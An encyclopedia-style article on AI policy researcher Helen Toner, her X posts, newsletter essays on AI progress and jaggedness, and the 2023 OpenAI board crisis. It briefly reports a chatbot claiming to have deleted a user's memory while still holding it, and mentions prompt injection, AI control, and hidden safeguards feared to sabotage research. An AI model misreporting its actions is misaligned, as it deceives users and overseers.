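# Helen Toner's posts on X about AI progress and policy

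## Helen Toner, her X account and her newsletter

Helen Toner is an Australian AI policy researcher who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. On X, she posts as @hlntnr about how AI is improving, how the companies that build it behave, and who should get advanced chips and capabilities. She writes at greater length in *Rising Tide*, a newsletter she launched on Substack in April 2025.

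### Career

Toner has a degree in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne and a master's in security studies from Georgetown. According to her official CSET biography, *Helen Toner*, she worked first as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then moved to Beijing to study Mandarin and the Chinese AI industry, as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. She said in a ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), that she spent nine months of 2018 there.

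In 2019 she helped found CSET, where she became director of strategy and foundational research grants and ran a multimillion-dollar technical grants programme. She took over from Dewey Murdick as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET still called her interim executive director when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but her biography, which has entries up to August 2026, lists her as executive director.

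Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced her in the interview *Helen Toner* as best known for her part in the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in late 2023.

Toner told ChinaTalk that she had her feet in two worlds. She comes from the AI safety community, where many people expect AI to match or pass human ability soon. Most of her colleagues at CSET do not think that way, and the centre is known for work based on data and documents, such as Chinese military procurement records, rather than forecasts. She hoped to bring the two worlds closer. She thought the gap between the systems researchers can test and the hypothetical ones people fear had narrowed enough in two years for CSET's methods to apply to both.

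### The account on X

Digg, a site that aggregates news and social media, listed Toner's X account at about 36,000 followers in June 2026. Its software sorted 200 of her recent posts by topic. The largest share (19.8%) was about frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Next were policy and regulation (17.5%), the automation of AI research (13.9%), the unevenness of AI ability across tasks, called "jaggedness" (12.2%), China (10.7%) and chip supply chains (3.3%).

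These numbers are less exact than they look. A plain count of 200 posts would give shares in steps of half a percentage point, and only one of the six figures, 17.5%, fits. The software probably split single posts between topics, weighted them, or worked from a slightly different total. The categories also overlap. In 2026 Toner spoke to the *New York Times* and CNN about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. A post on that subject could reasonably go under either companies or policy.

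The ranking is still useful as a rough guide to her attention. Companies and regulation together make up more than a third of the sample, and the two topics about how AI improves make up about a quarter. China and chips make up 14%, which is less than one might expect from someone whose institution became known for its work on China. The sample covers only recent posts, so it is a poor guide to what she wrote about in 2025 and can't show what she wrote about in the weeks around the OpenAI board crisis.

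Automated AI research is probably prominent partly because of her job at CSET, which held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. The news site Axios covered the resulting report in January 2026. The topic also connects her two communities, since people who expect very rapid progress usually expect it to come from AI systems that improve their successors.

Toner told ChinaTalk that attention in Washington was shifting from institutional brands to individual ones. Some of her staff were eager to try building their own, she said, while others, especially those from the intelligence agencies, dreaded going on Twitter. She wanted CSET to find a way to work in that environment without giving up on good faith and facts.

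### What survives of the posts

Researchers have only an incomplete record of Toner's posts. Many survive only as quotations in newspapers and newsletters, where reporters pick the sharp sentence from a thread and leave out later qualifications and the replies. A collection built from these quotations will therefore make Toner look more combative, and more preoccupied with the news, than her full feed would.

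If an article quotes one of Toner's posts without dating it, the article's own date shows only the latest day she could have written the post. That may be enough for a post about a long-running argument, but not for deciding whether she made a point first on X or in an essay.

Toner also has an account on Bluesky, a rival network, and some of her 2025 texts have been found there but not on X. She may well have posted the same words on both, as many people do, but the two networks have different audiences and a post draws different replies on each. A text known only from Bluesky therefore counts as a Bluesky post until someone finds it on X.

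### *Rising Tide*

In the newsletter's description, reproduced on Newsletterly, Toner distinguishes *Rising Tide* from her work at CSET. CSET would continue to publish her rigorous, carefully reviewed work. *Rising Tide* was an experiment in which she would think in public, share more speculative ideas and cover subjects outside CSET's focus on national security. She promised "intermittent thoughts" on the transition to a world with extremely advanced AI.

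The start was anything but intermittent. Toner (2025) published three essays in the first five days and seven by the end of June.

| Date in 2025 | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | "Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short | Why even human-level AI in the 2030s should be startling |
| 3 April | The core challenge of AI alignment is "steerability" | Whether anyone can steer an AI system at all, as distinct from where to steer it |
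| 5 April | Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse | Using the time before a dangerous capability spreads |
| 23 April | 2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026 | How good AI will get at tasks beyond mathematics and coding |
| 12 May | In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI | Keeping creativity and competition while facing the risks |
| 6 June | Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually | The publicity around Stargate UAE, a computing project in the Gulf |
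| 30 June | Unresolved debates about the future of AI | The limits of current methods, AI that improves AI, and AI as a tool |

After the opening burst, Toner published an essay every 18 to 25 days, including a guest essay on 21 July. The newsletter then slowed. She told subscribers that her new role at CSET had cut into her posting in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of a talk she gave in early October 2025 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. She hoped to publish at least a couple more pieces before the end of the year but warned that the rate would stay lower.

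*Rising Tide* slowed more than that warning suggested. In May 2026 Newsletterly, a directory of newsletters, listed it as inactive, with the last post five months old, which dates that post to around December 2025. Toner made her longer statements in 2026 elsewhere, including Senate testimony in April and a summer op-ed in *Fortune* about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to CSET's summary of the op-ed, she treated the attack as evidence of a major blind spot in AI policy.

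For most of 2025, it makes sense to ask which essay a given post belongs to. Because of the gap, posts from the first months of 2026 usually have no corresponding essay, and a good part of Digg's sample may well date from those months.

### Earlier posts and announcement posts

Toner's posts fall into three groups based on how they relate to her essays. An *earlier post* makes a point before she publishes the essay that develops it. An *announcement post* summarizes or promotes an essay when it comes out or afterward. The remaining posts aren't tied to an essay.

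If Toner makes the same argument on X and in *Rising Tide*, the timing of the post affects what it shows about her views. An earlier post shows that she held the view before she wrote the essay, and replies on X may have helped shape the essay. A post announcing the essay adds very little evidence, and counting the two as separate statements would count one opinion twice. The announcement can still show which part of a long argument she thought worth repeating, and sometimes she adds a doubt or an emphasis that the essay lacks.

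Posts are sometimes hard to sort this way. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* was a talk in Berkeley before it went out to Toner's subscribers. A post on the same theme from the days in between would count as an earlier post under the definition, but it would not be the first appearance of the idea.

### An example: the posts on personalized AI

The July 2025 guest essay is a useful test because someone else wrote it, which makes Toner's contribution easy to identify. Its author, Miranda Bogen, runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. She was on the AI policy team at Meta, Facebook's parent company, when she met Toner.

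In her introduction to the essay, Toner wrote that she kept coming back to two stories. In the first, Facebook used its data to detect when users felt worthless or vulnerable and sold that information to advertisers, so a teenage girl who had just deleted a selfie might see an ad for beauty products. The second was the reports about chatbots driving users to psychosis, divorce and suicide, sometimes aided by crude personalization features. She concluded that AI companies would keep pushing towards personalization and that nobody was on track to mitigate the resulting harms, or even to understand them.

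Her posts that month were announcements that repeated both stories without new evidence. She added that she was unsure how large the harm would turn out to be.

That seems the right thing to be unsure about. The Facebook story is about advertising, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. The chatbot stories are more relevant, but personalization played a part in only some of them, and none shows how often such things happen or whether they would have happened anyway.

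Bogen's essay, *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, describes four ways companies tailor a chatbot to its user. They can enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They can also store past conversations or summaries of them, extract individual facts about the user, or build a profile that includes predicted preferences and habits. Her team found the controls for these features confusing. In their tests, a request to delete a memory sometimes worked. At other times, the chatbot replied that the memory was gone and disclosed only when pressed that it still had the information and was withholding it.

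This is the essay's most striking finding, but the support for it is thin. One reader commented that they failed to reproduce it with ChatGPT and that it did not appear in the research brief the essay draws on. A single failed attempt proves little, since Bogen describes the behaviour as unpredictable, but a claim like this still needs a published transcript.

Her argument about incentives does not depend on it. Chatbots built on large language models are fairly interchangeable, so a customer can leave whenever a competitor releases something better. A chatbot that remembers its user is harder to leave. Companies that need money for computing power will also be under pressure to exploit the data they have collected, through advertising or by holding users' attention longer. A general assistant also combines information that people used to keep separate. Someone might use it for work emails,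 blood test results and a household budget, and later have it negotiate with a life insurance company.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less alarmed. In *AI Companion Piece*, he asks why the insurance example should count as a harm at all. If the assistant is negotiating on the user's behalf, the user should want it to know as much as possible, and a human adviser would certainly take the blood tests into account. He does accept the worry that the assistant will instead serve its developer, maximizing engagement and revenue at the user's expense. Even then, he expects people to be able to leave. People stay on social networks because their friends are there, but a chatbot user can move to another decent product and start afresh. He also expects the harms to grow gradually, so people can fix them once they become clear.

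This last step is the weak one, as Zvi partly concedes, because harms can't be fixed until someone notices them. Bogen points out that safety testers usually examine a model without the personal information it would accumulate in real use. Zvi agrees and thinks this "might be the real problem", since testing the default versions is already hard and privacy law will get in the way of testing personalized ones. They disagree about how harmful personalization is likely to be, but agree that present tests would not reveal the harm.

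In a study of AI persuasion led by Kobi Hackenburg, which Zvi quotes, personalization made chatbots more persuasive by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and by less than one point whichever technique the researchers used. A tenfold increase in the scale of the model added 1.6 points, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that presumably differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart. On these figures, personalization was a minor factor in 2025. Zvi guesses that the techniques were still in their infancy, and Hackenburg agreed. The study also measured persuasion, whereas Toner's second story is about people who come to depend on a chatbot or lose touch with reality while using it.

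Toner returned to the subject later in 2025 in a conversation with Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk. Schneider told her that he had spent several days trying to fall in love with a chatbot and had failed. He complained that TikTok had figured him out in 45 seconds, while the chatbots could not do it in ten minutes. Toner agreed that there was a long way to go. She also named AI companions, especially for children, as a problem for which society had no framework.

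## How fast and how evenly AI improves

In March 2025, Toner complained in a post that people were discussing only two futures for AI: very fast progress and total stagnation. She spent much of that year on the possibilities in between. In April she posted about timelines, whether anyone can steer an advanced AI system, and how far the recent gains in mathematics and coding would spread. In June she asked whether AI will remain "just a tool". She came closest to answering her own complaint in her October talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, which describes a future in which AI keeps improving but also keeps failing at things that look easy.

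### Timelines

In her first *Rising Tide* essay, Toner recalls how people disagreed about AI timelines before ChatGPT. People with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They thought preparing for it could take just as long, so they wanted to start at once on safety research, international agreement about which systems were too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that such systems would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and wanted to concentrate on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible disagreement for its time. The burden of proof lay with people who had short timelines, and she cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

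By 2025 the two sides had moved much closer together. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Toner argues that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now expect human-level AI in three to twenty years. Even a date of 2040 falls within the period that early advocates of preparation had in mind, so sceptics have lost their old reason for doing nothing. The argument holds for both 2028 and 2040, provided the preparations would take years or decades.

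A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* replied that timelines had shortened only among people Toner knows in tech circles. The commenter said that two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them. The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that technologists underestimate physics. A reader of Toner's newsletter thought the essay wasn't very rigorous and said the burden of proof was still on those who expect fast progress.

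Both objections to her evidence are fair, because it is a survey of opinion among people who follow AI closely, and they can all be wrong. But neither objection gives a reason to be confident that human-level AI is more than twenty years away, and the case for waiting would need one.

The most detailed forecasts have since moved in both directions. In the same week as Toner's essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. A writer known as titotal criticized the model behind its dates, and *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded "a few outright errors". Corrections from titotal and another critic moved one median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

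In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports the forecasters' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In April 2025, the short end of Toner's range for human-level AI was three years. The forecasters now give roughly even odds that something stronger will arrive sooner than that. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is limited evidence for a specific date, but Toner's argument never depended on knowing the date precisely.

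### Steerability

Two days after the timelines essay, Toner published another on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She separates where to steer a system from whether it can be steered at all, and considers steerability the core challenge.

The distinction matters because people who argue about whose values an AI should follow assume that its developer can make it follow someone's. A government and a company might agree on the goal and still have no reliable way to make the system pursue it. Even people who disagree about the goal share an interest in solving this problem. Steerability alone would not make AI safe, since a steerable system would pursue bad goals as reliably as good ones.

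### Verification and generalization

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner attributes the jump in mathematics and coding to how companies train "reasoning models", a family that began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. A company starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text. It then gives the model a problem, and the model generates a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps towards an answer. The training process makes similar chains more likely if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong. The company repeats this until the model is very good at solving such problems.

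This method, reinforcement learning, had already produced superhuman Go players in the 2010s. The bottleneck is grading, because human graders are slow and expensive, and harder problems need more specialized people. A proof checker can grade mathematics and a set of tests can grade code, so the amount of training in those fields depends mainly on computing power. Automatic grading also helps after training, because a model can attempt one problem many times and submit the best attempt. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI reasoning test with 1,024 attempts at each problem and an undisclosed method for choosing among them.

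Toner thinks reasoning models work best where answers are easy to check, whereas people often say they work best where answers are clearly right or wrong. For example, whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. It is easy to check whether a poem satisfies a list of constraints, even though there is no single right poem.

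Her two big questions follow from this: where else companies can grade hard problems automatically, and how far skill learned on such problems will carry over to other tasks. For AI to keep advancing rapidly, at least one answer has to be favourable.

The most flexible way to extend automatic grading is to use a language model as the grader. Judging work is often easier than doing it. Toner, for example, calls herself a terrible designer but can tell a good logo from an amateur one. However, the model's grades may not match what people care about, such as whether a chemical synthesis would really work. This is also a steerability problem, since training pushes a model towards whatever the grader rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

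The evidence on generalization was encouraging but hard to interpret. Researchers had found that adding code to the training text improved models on logical problems that involved no code. Reasoning models had also developed useful general behaviors, such as detecting a mistake and trying again. But Toner wasn't sure whether OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool for web research, was good because skill from mathematics and coding had carried over or because OpenAI had found a way to train on browsing tasks at scale.

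Toner's best guess was that automatic grading would spread to some new fields but cover only a small proportion of what people want from AI. For much of the rest, she guessed that models would generalize well enough to perform excellently from hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples in a field. She did not know how broad such a field could be. One set of examples might be enough for "be a personal assistant", or companies might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

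One reader added that graders differ in how well they measure partial progress. For example, a program can pass seven of ten tests, while a proof gets no reward until it is complete. A second reader was unsure how well skill at exploration would transfer between fields. Working out what to try next is most of the task in research and development, and the reader thought that this judgment comes partly from experience in the particular field. If so, a model trained on well-defined problems could still be poor at directing research.

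### "Just a tool"

Toner had already raised her June question in a talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, posted on 30 May 2025. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), she discusses how far current methods can go, given their hallucinations (confident false statements), unreliability, limited memory and diminishing returns to training. She also asks how much AI can improve AI. Google had used its Gemini model to speed up training by 1%, saving millions of dollars, but bugs, poor research judgment and physical constraints might slow further gains.

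The remaining debate is about whether AI will continue to be a tool. AI models in 2025 mostly behaved like conventional tools, but Toner sets out the case that this will change in the essay version, *Unresolved debates about the future of AI* (2025). Developers "grow" AI systems through training rather than building them part by part, as engineers build ordinary machines. The systems show signs of awareness of their own situation, and companies have strong commercial incentives to make them more autonomous and more general. The result might be closer to a self-sustaining process of optimization than to a tool.

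There is now more evidence of situational awareness. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on how Claude Opus 4.6 handled BrowseComp, a test of web search. After a long search, the model began to suspect that the task was artificial. But the commercial argument is probably stronger, because it requires no claim about what happens inside a model. A company can charge more for an assistant that works for a day without supervision than for one that needs constant instructions.

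### Taking jaggedness seriously

In her October talk, Toner gives three examples of AI succeeding at something impressive and failing at something basic. In one, from late 2024, the best models got about half the questions right on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. The same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner thought her three-year-old would probably be able to count the crossings within a year but would be nowhere close to answering the PhD questions.

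The next example comes from AI Village, a website where AI models use computers to pursue a goal. Google's Gemini managed to sell some merchandise and wrote a blog post about the experience, complaining of bugs such as an unresponsive publish button. Nearly all of the "bugs" were Gemini failing to click in the right place.

Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its employees. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and discussed requests with customers. But it made up a Venmo address for payments and told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

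The term "jagged" comes from a study co-written by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in the workplace. It means that among tasks that seem about equally hard to people, some are very easy for AI and others are beyond it. Toner suggests several reasons why this might continue, starting with the difficulty of verifying some kinds of work. Companies can't easily grade a business strategy whose results will take years to appear, or a plan for a child's summer that has to fit together camps, dates, friends and reviews.

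Another reason is that the context a model needs is easier to provide for some jobs than for others. A programmer can paste a codebase into a model because it is already text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages CSET's finances, and who has to use several awkward university portals, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to contact for an exception. A system that learned all this for Georgetown probably wouldn't be much use elsewhere.

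Some users of AI also have to deal with adversaries. No one is trying to trick the model when a scientist uses it for research, but a company that puts an AI agent on the open web has to worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Military users face an enemy with a strong incentive to make the system fail.

Finally, Toner discusses physical work. Automated laboratories can already mix some materials and measure their properties, but her husband, a chemist, does a different kind of research. He builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. She doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could match the advice he might get by video from a scientist with 40 or 50 years in the lab. That advice would count as "cognitive" work under the common definition, which covers anything a person can do remotely. One reader, who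 had helped teach an electronics lab over Zoom during the pandemic, called teaching that way "damn near impossible".

Some of these causes will probably last longer than others. Better training methods may solve much of the verification problem, and companies can reorganize their records so that AI can use them. Physical work needs machines as well as better models, and adversaries could become a bigger problem as AI agents handle more money.

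Toner says that continued jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with severe disruption in the short run. She does not predict slow or harmless progress, and she added a note for newsletter readers who might take the talk as reassurance. She is interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, because these affect who gains power and who can manage the situation. Toner, a former chemical engineering student, compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates, where the temperature eventually evens out after a lot of turbulence.

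She tentatively concludes that organizations that can change their processes to suit AI, particularly new ones, will have a large advantage. She also suggests that teams of people and AI, which she calls "centaurs", may stay useful for a long time. That would make the influence of AI advisers on powerful people more important. It would also favour AI control, in which developers use other AI systems to monitor and restrain a powerful AI that may not be aligned.

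In the written version, she added that if AI improves unevenly, people should push forward its use in safety research, biodefence and cyberdefence now, because it could otherwise remain bad at them. Waiting for it to get good at them might make sense if it improved evenly. This is her most practical conclusion, and it holds even if lasting unevenness is only a possibility.

### The case that the gaps will close

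Toner's clearest example of the opposing view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He equates GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A single scale like this can't represent a model that can answer PhD-level questions but can't count line crossings.

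The argument in *AI 2027* is harder to dismiss. According to *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, *AI 2027* holds that language models only have to keep improving at the abilities needed to automate AI research, and that other abilities can catch up later. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 implies that many abilities will arrive close together. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, interprets the term as AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research, along with the scientific research that people at most companies could do remotely.

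Other people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does and that an employer could use without changing its processes. Toner accepts that something like this may exist at some point, but thinks less complete systems will probably have transformed everything else by then.

Toner is less specific about automated research. She says its proponents might be right, but quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who distrusts arguments that extend a trend to its end point and ignore what happens along the way. His warning is reasonable, but it doesn't address the argument in *AI 2027*, which gives a mechanism for closing the gaps.

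Her list of causes gives a better answer. An automated researcher might invent much better training methods, but it would still need a way to tell good business strategies from bad ones, and it would still lack the knowledge in the heads of Georgetown's finance staff. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

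Toner's guess from April supports the other side, though. If a few thousand examples are enough to make a model excellent in a broad field, automated researchers could work field by field and the gaps might close quickly, but closing them will take much longer if every narrow task needs its own examples. The disagreement about jaggedness is therefore largely about how well models generalize, a question she had left open six months earlier.

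She has also worked on automated research with people who expect it soon. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on CSET's July 2025 workshop, includes Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research among its co-authors. It describes some observers who expect full automation, with a rapid acceleration in AI abilities and less human understanding and control. Others regard AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Participants tried and failed to agree on what to expect, according to the Cognitive Revolution episode *Approaching the AI Event Horizon*, in which Toner discussed the report.

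AI companies can also make their models uneven on purpose, which Toner doesn't list as a cause of unevenness. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 safeguards against certain requests related to frontier AI development and disclosed them in the model's system card, a long technical document. Critics feared that the hidden safeguards could sabotage AI researchers' work. Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguards visible, as Simon Willison recounts on his blog.

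### Evidence from 2026

The results in mathematics fit Toner's point about verification well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

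The proof described in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) is also an example of a centaur, a human and an AI working as a team. Zvi quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge supplied judgment about which approach to take, which a proof checker cannot grade.

Progress on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast AI can close a single gap with humans. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%, as Zvi reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Its improvement of almost 30 points over the standard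 setup supports Toner's claim that much depends on how well people adapt their methods to AI.

In March 2026 Kirgis found that the best models were already basically at human level on SimpleBench, a set of simple reasoning tasks. A year and a half earlier, the best models had scored half as well. He warned that developers can optimize models for such tests in ways that don't carry over to other tasks.

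These results are evidence against treating a particular failure as a permanent limit, but they are weaker evidence that jaggedness in general is disappearing. Designers of such tests look for tasks that people do easily and AI does poorly, so a new test tends to begin with a large gap, which then shrinks. The tests are also on the easier side of Toner's divide because a computer can score the answers. Success at something like her colleague's finance job would be stronger evidence.

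The evidence on AI's progress in physical work is mixed. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned such tasks from video demonstrations in which a person operated the robot remotely. The newsletter Understanding AI is more sceptical. It argues that most physical jobs involve handling objects, which is much harder to teach a robot than dancing, and that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most. Its main objection is that nobody has worked out how to make robots generalize as people do.

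That may be starting to change. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI was disbanding its stand-alone robotics team as its general models began running robots. If those models prove reliable outside demonstrations, AI's abilities will differ less between cognitive and physical work than Toner expected.

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, the other gaps close quickly. In the shortest forecasts, the lagging abilities catch up within months of the automation of AI research. If ordinary administrative jobs were automated several years after AI research, that would favour Toner's view.

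## OpenAI's conduct and the 2023 board crisis

Several of Toner's posts about AI progress have a matching essay, but most of her posts about OpenAI do not. None of the seven essays from *Rising Tide*'s first three months is about her time on the company's board, which she has described in interviews and under oath. Those longer accounts help in judging three short posts: her resignation statement of November 2023, a criticism of OpenAI's policy work in October 2025, and a reply to a former colleague's testimony in November 2025.

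### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a for-profit arm, and the nonprofit's board oversaw both. The directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. They had no comparable duty to make money for investors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, was at first "cautiously optimistic" about this structure, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed.

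By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent directors. Toner had joined in 2021, and D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

Much of the detail about what happened next comes from a 2024 lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. In a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak.

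Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and removed Brockman from the board. On Sunday they offered the job of interim chief executive to Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, while Altman agreed to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees were threatening to quit, TechCentral reported. Sutskever changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Altman returned within days. Toner and McCauley resigned, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman.

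### The resignation post

When she stepped down, Toner wrote on X that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". She added that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She was responding to Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who had blamed the dismissal on effective altruism. Toner had ties to that movement, which tends to favour caution about building AGI. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) quotes both her statements and Khosla's accusation.

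The statement gave no examples of what the board had been unable to supervise, but Toner gradually supplied them. In May 2024 she told the TED AI Show that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for whatever worried the directors. Fortune (2024) reported that after years of this, all four directors who dismissed him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes long excerpts from Toner's own 2025 deposition, which is more specific. Toner said the directors learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund only after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner. Altman was on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She said he had also proposed a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin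 the board, but dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because Quora's product Poe gave him a conflict of interest. This surprised Toner because the board had already agreed that the unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models, and Poe used other companies' models. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to supervise them more actively.

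These examples fit the resignation post well. They concern what the directors knew and whether the board could stay independent, and none is a complaint that OpenAI was moving too fast.

Safety did play a part, though. According to Robison, Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, but McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and four of them involved safety. She said Altman had stalled over adding a safety expert to the board and had misrepresented which improvements to GPT-4 had passed safety review. She also said he had failed to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without review, and had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo could skip review.

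Most likely, safety was one of the main things the directors were trying to supervise, and they stopped trusting Altman's reports about it. Insisting on proper reviews might well have delayed some releases, but that does not mean the directors dismissed him to cause delay.

After the vote, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. She defended a similar view in comments to the *Journal*. Critics could instead cite her reply, which shows how much damage she was prepared to accept once the crisis had begun. But it is weak evidence of why she voted as she did, because she was answering a threat made after the vote.

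### How good was the board's evidence?

The evidence for the directors' complaints is uneven, but it is strong on the release of ChatGPT. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. The Verge's live blog of the trial covered both women's testimony (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis is close to Musk, but she was describing events she took part in.

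The memo is weaker because most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. In his deposition he admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

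Toner's testimony about the process leaves the board open to the same criticism. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, consulted their personnel files, or sought input from Microsoft. Murati testified that the board's process could not be trusted, although she also said that Altman had undermined her. Toner said that during the crisis Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", as quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

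In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She told the TED AI Show that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. McCauley supported the claim that he lied, testifying that Altman had falsely attributed to her the view that Toner should obviously leave. But Sutskever also supported asking Toner to leave at one point, and he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish.

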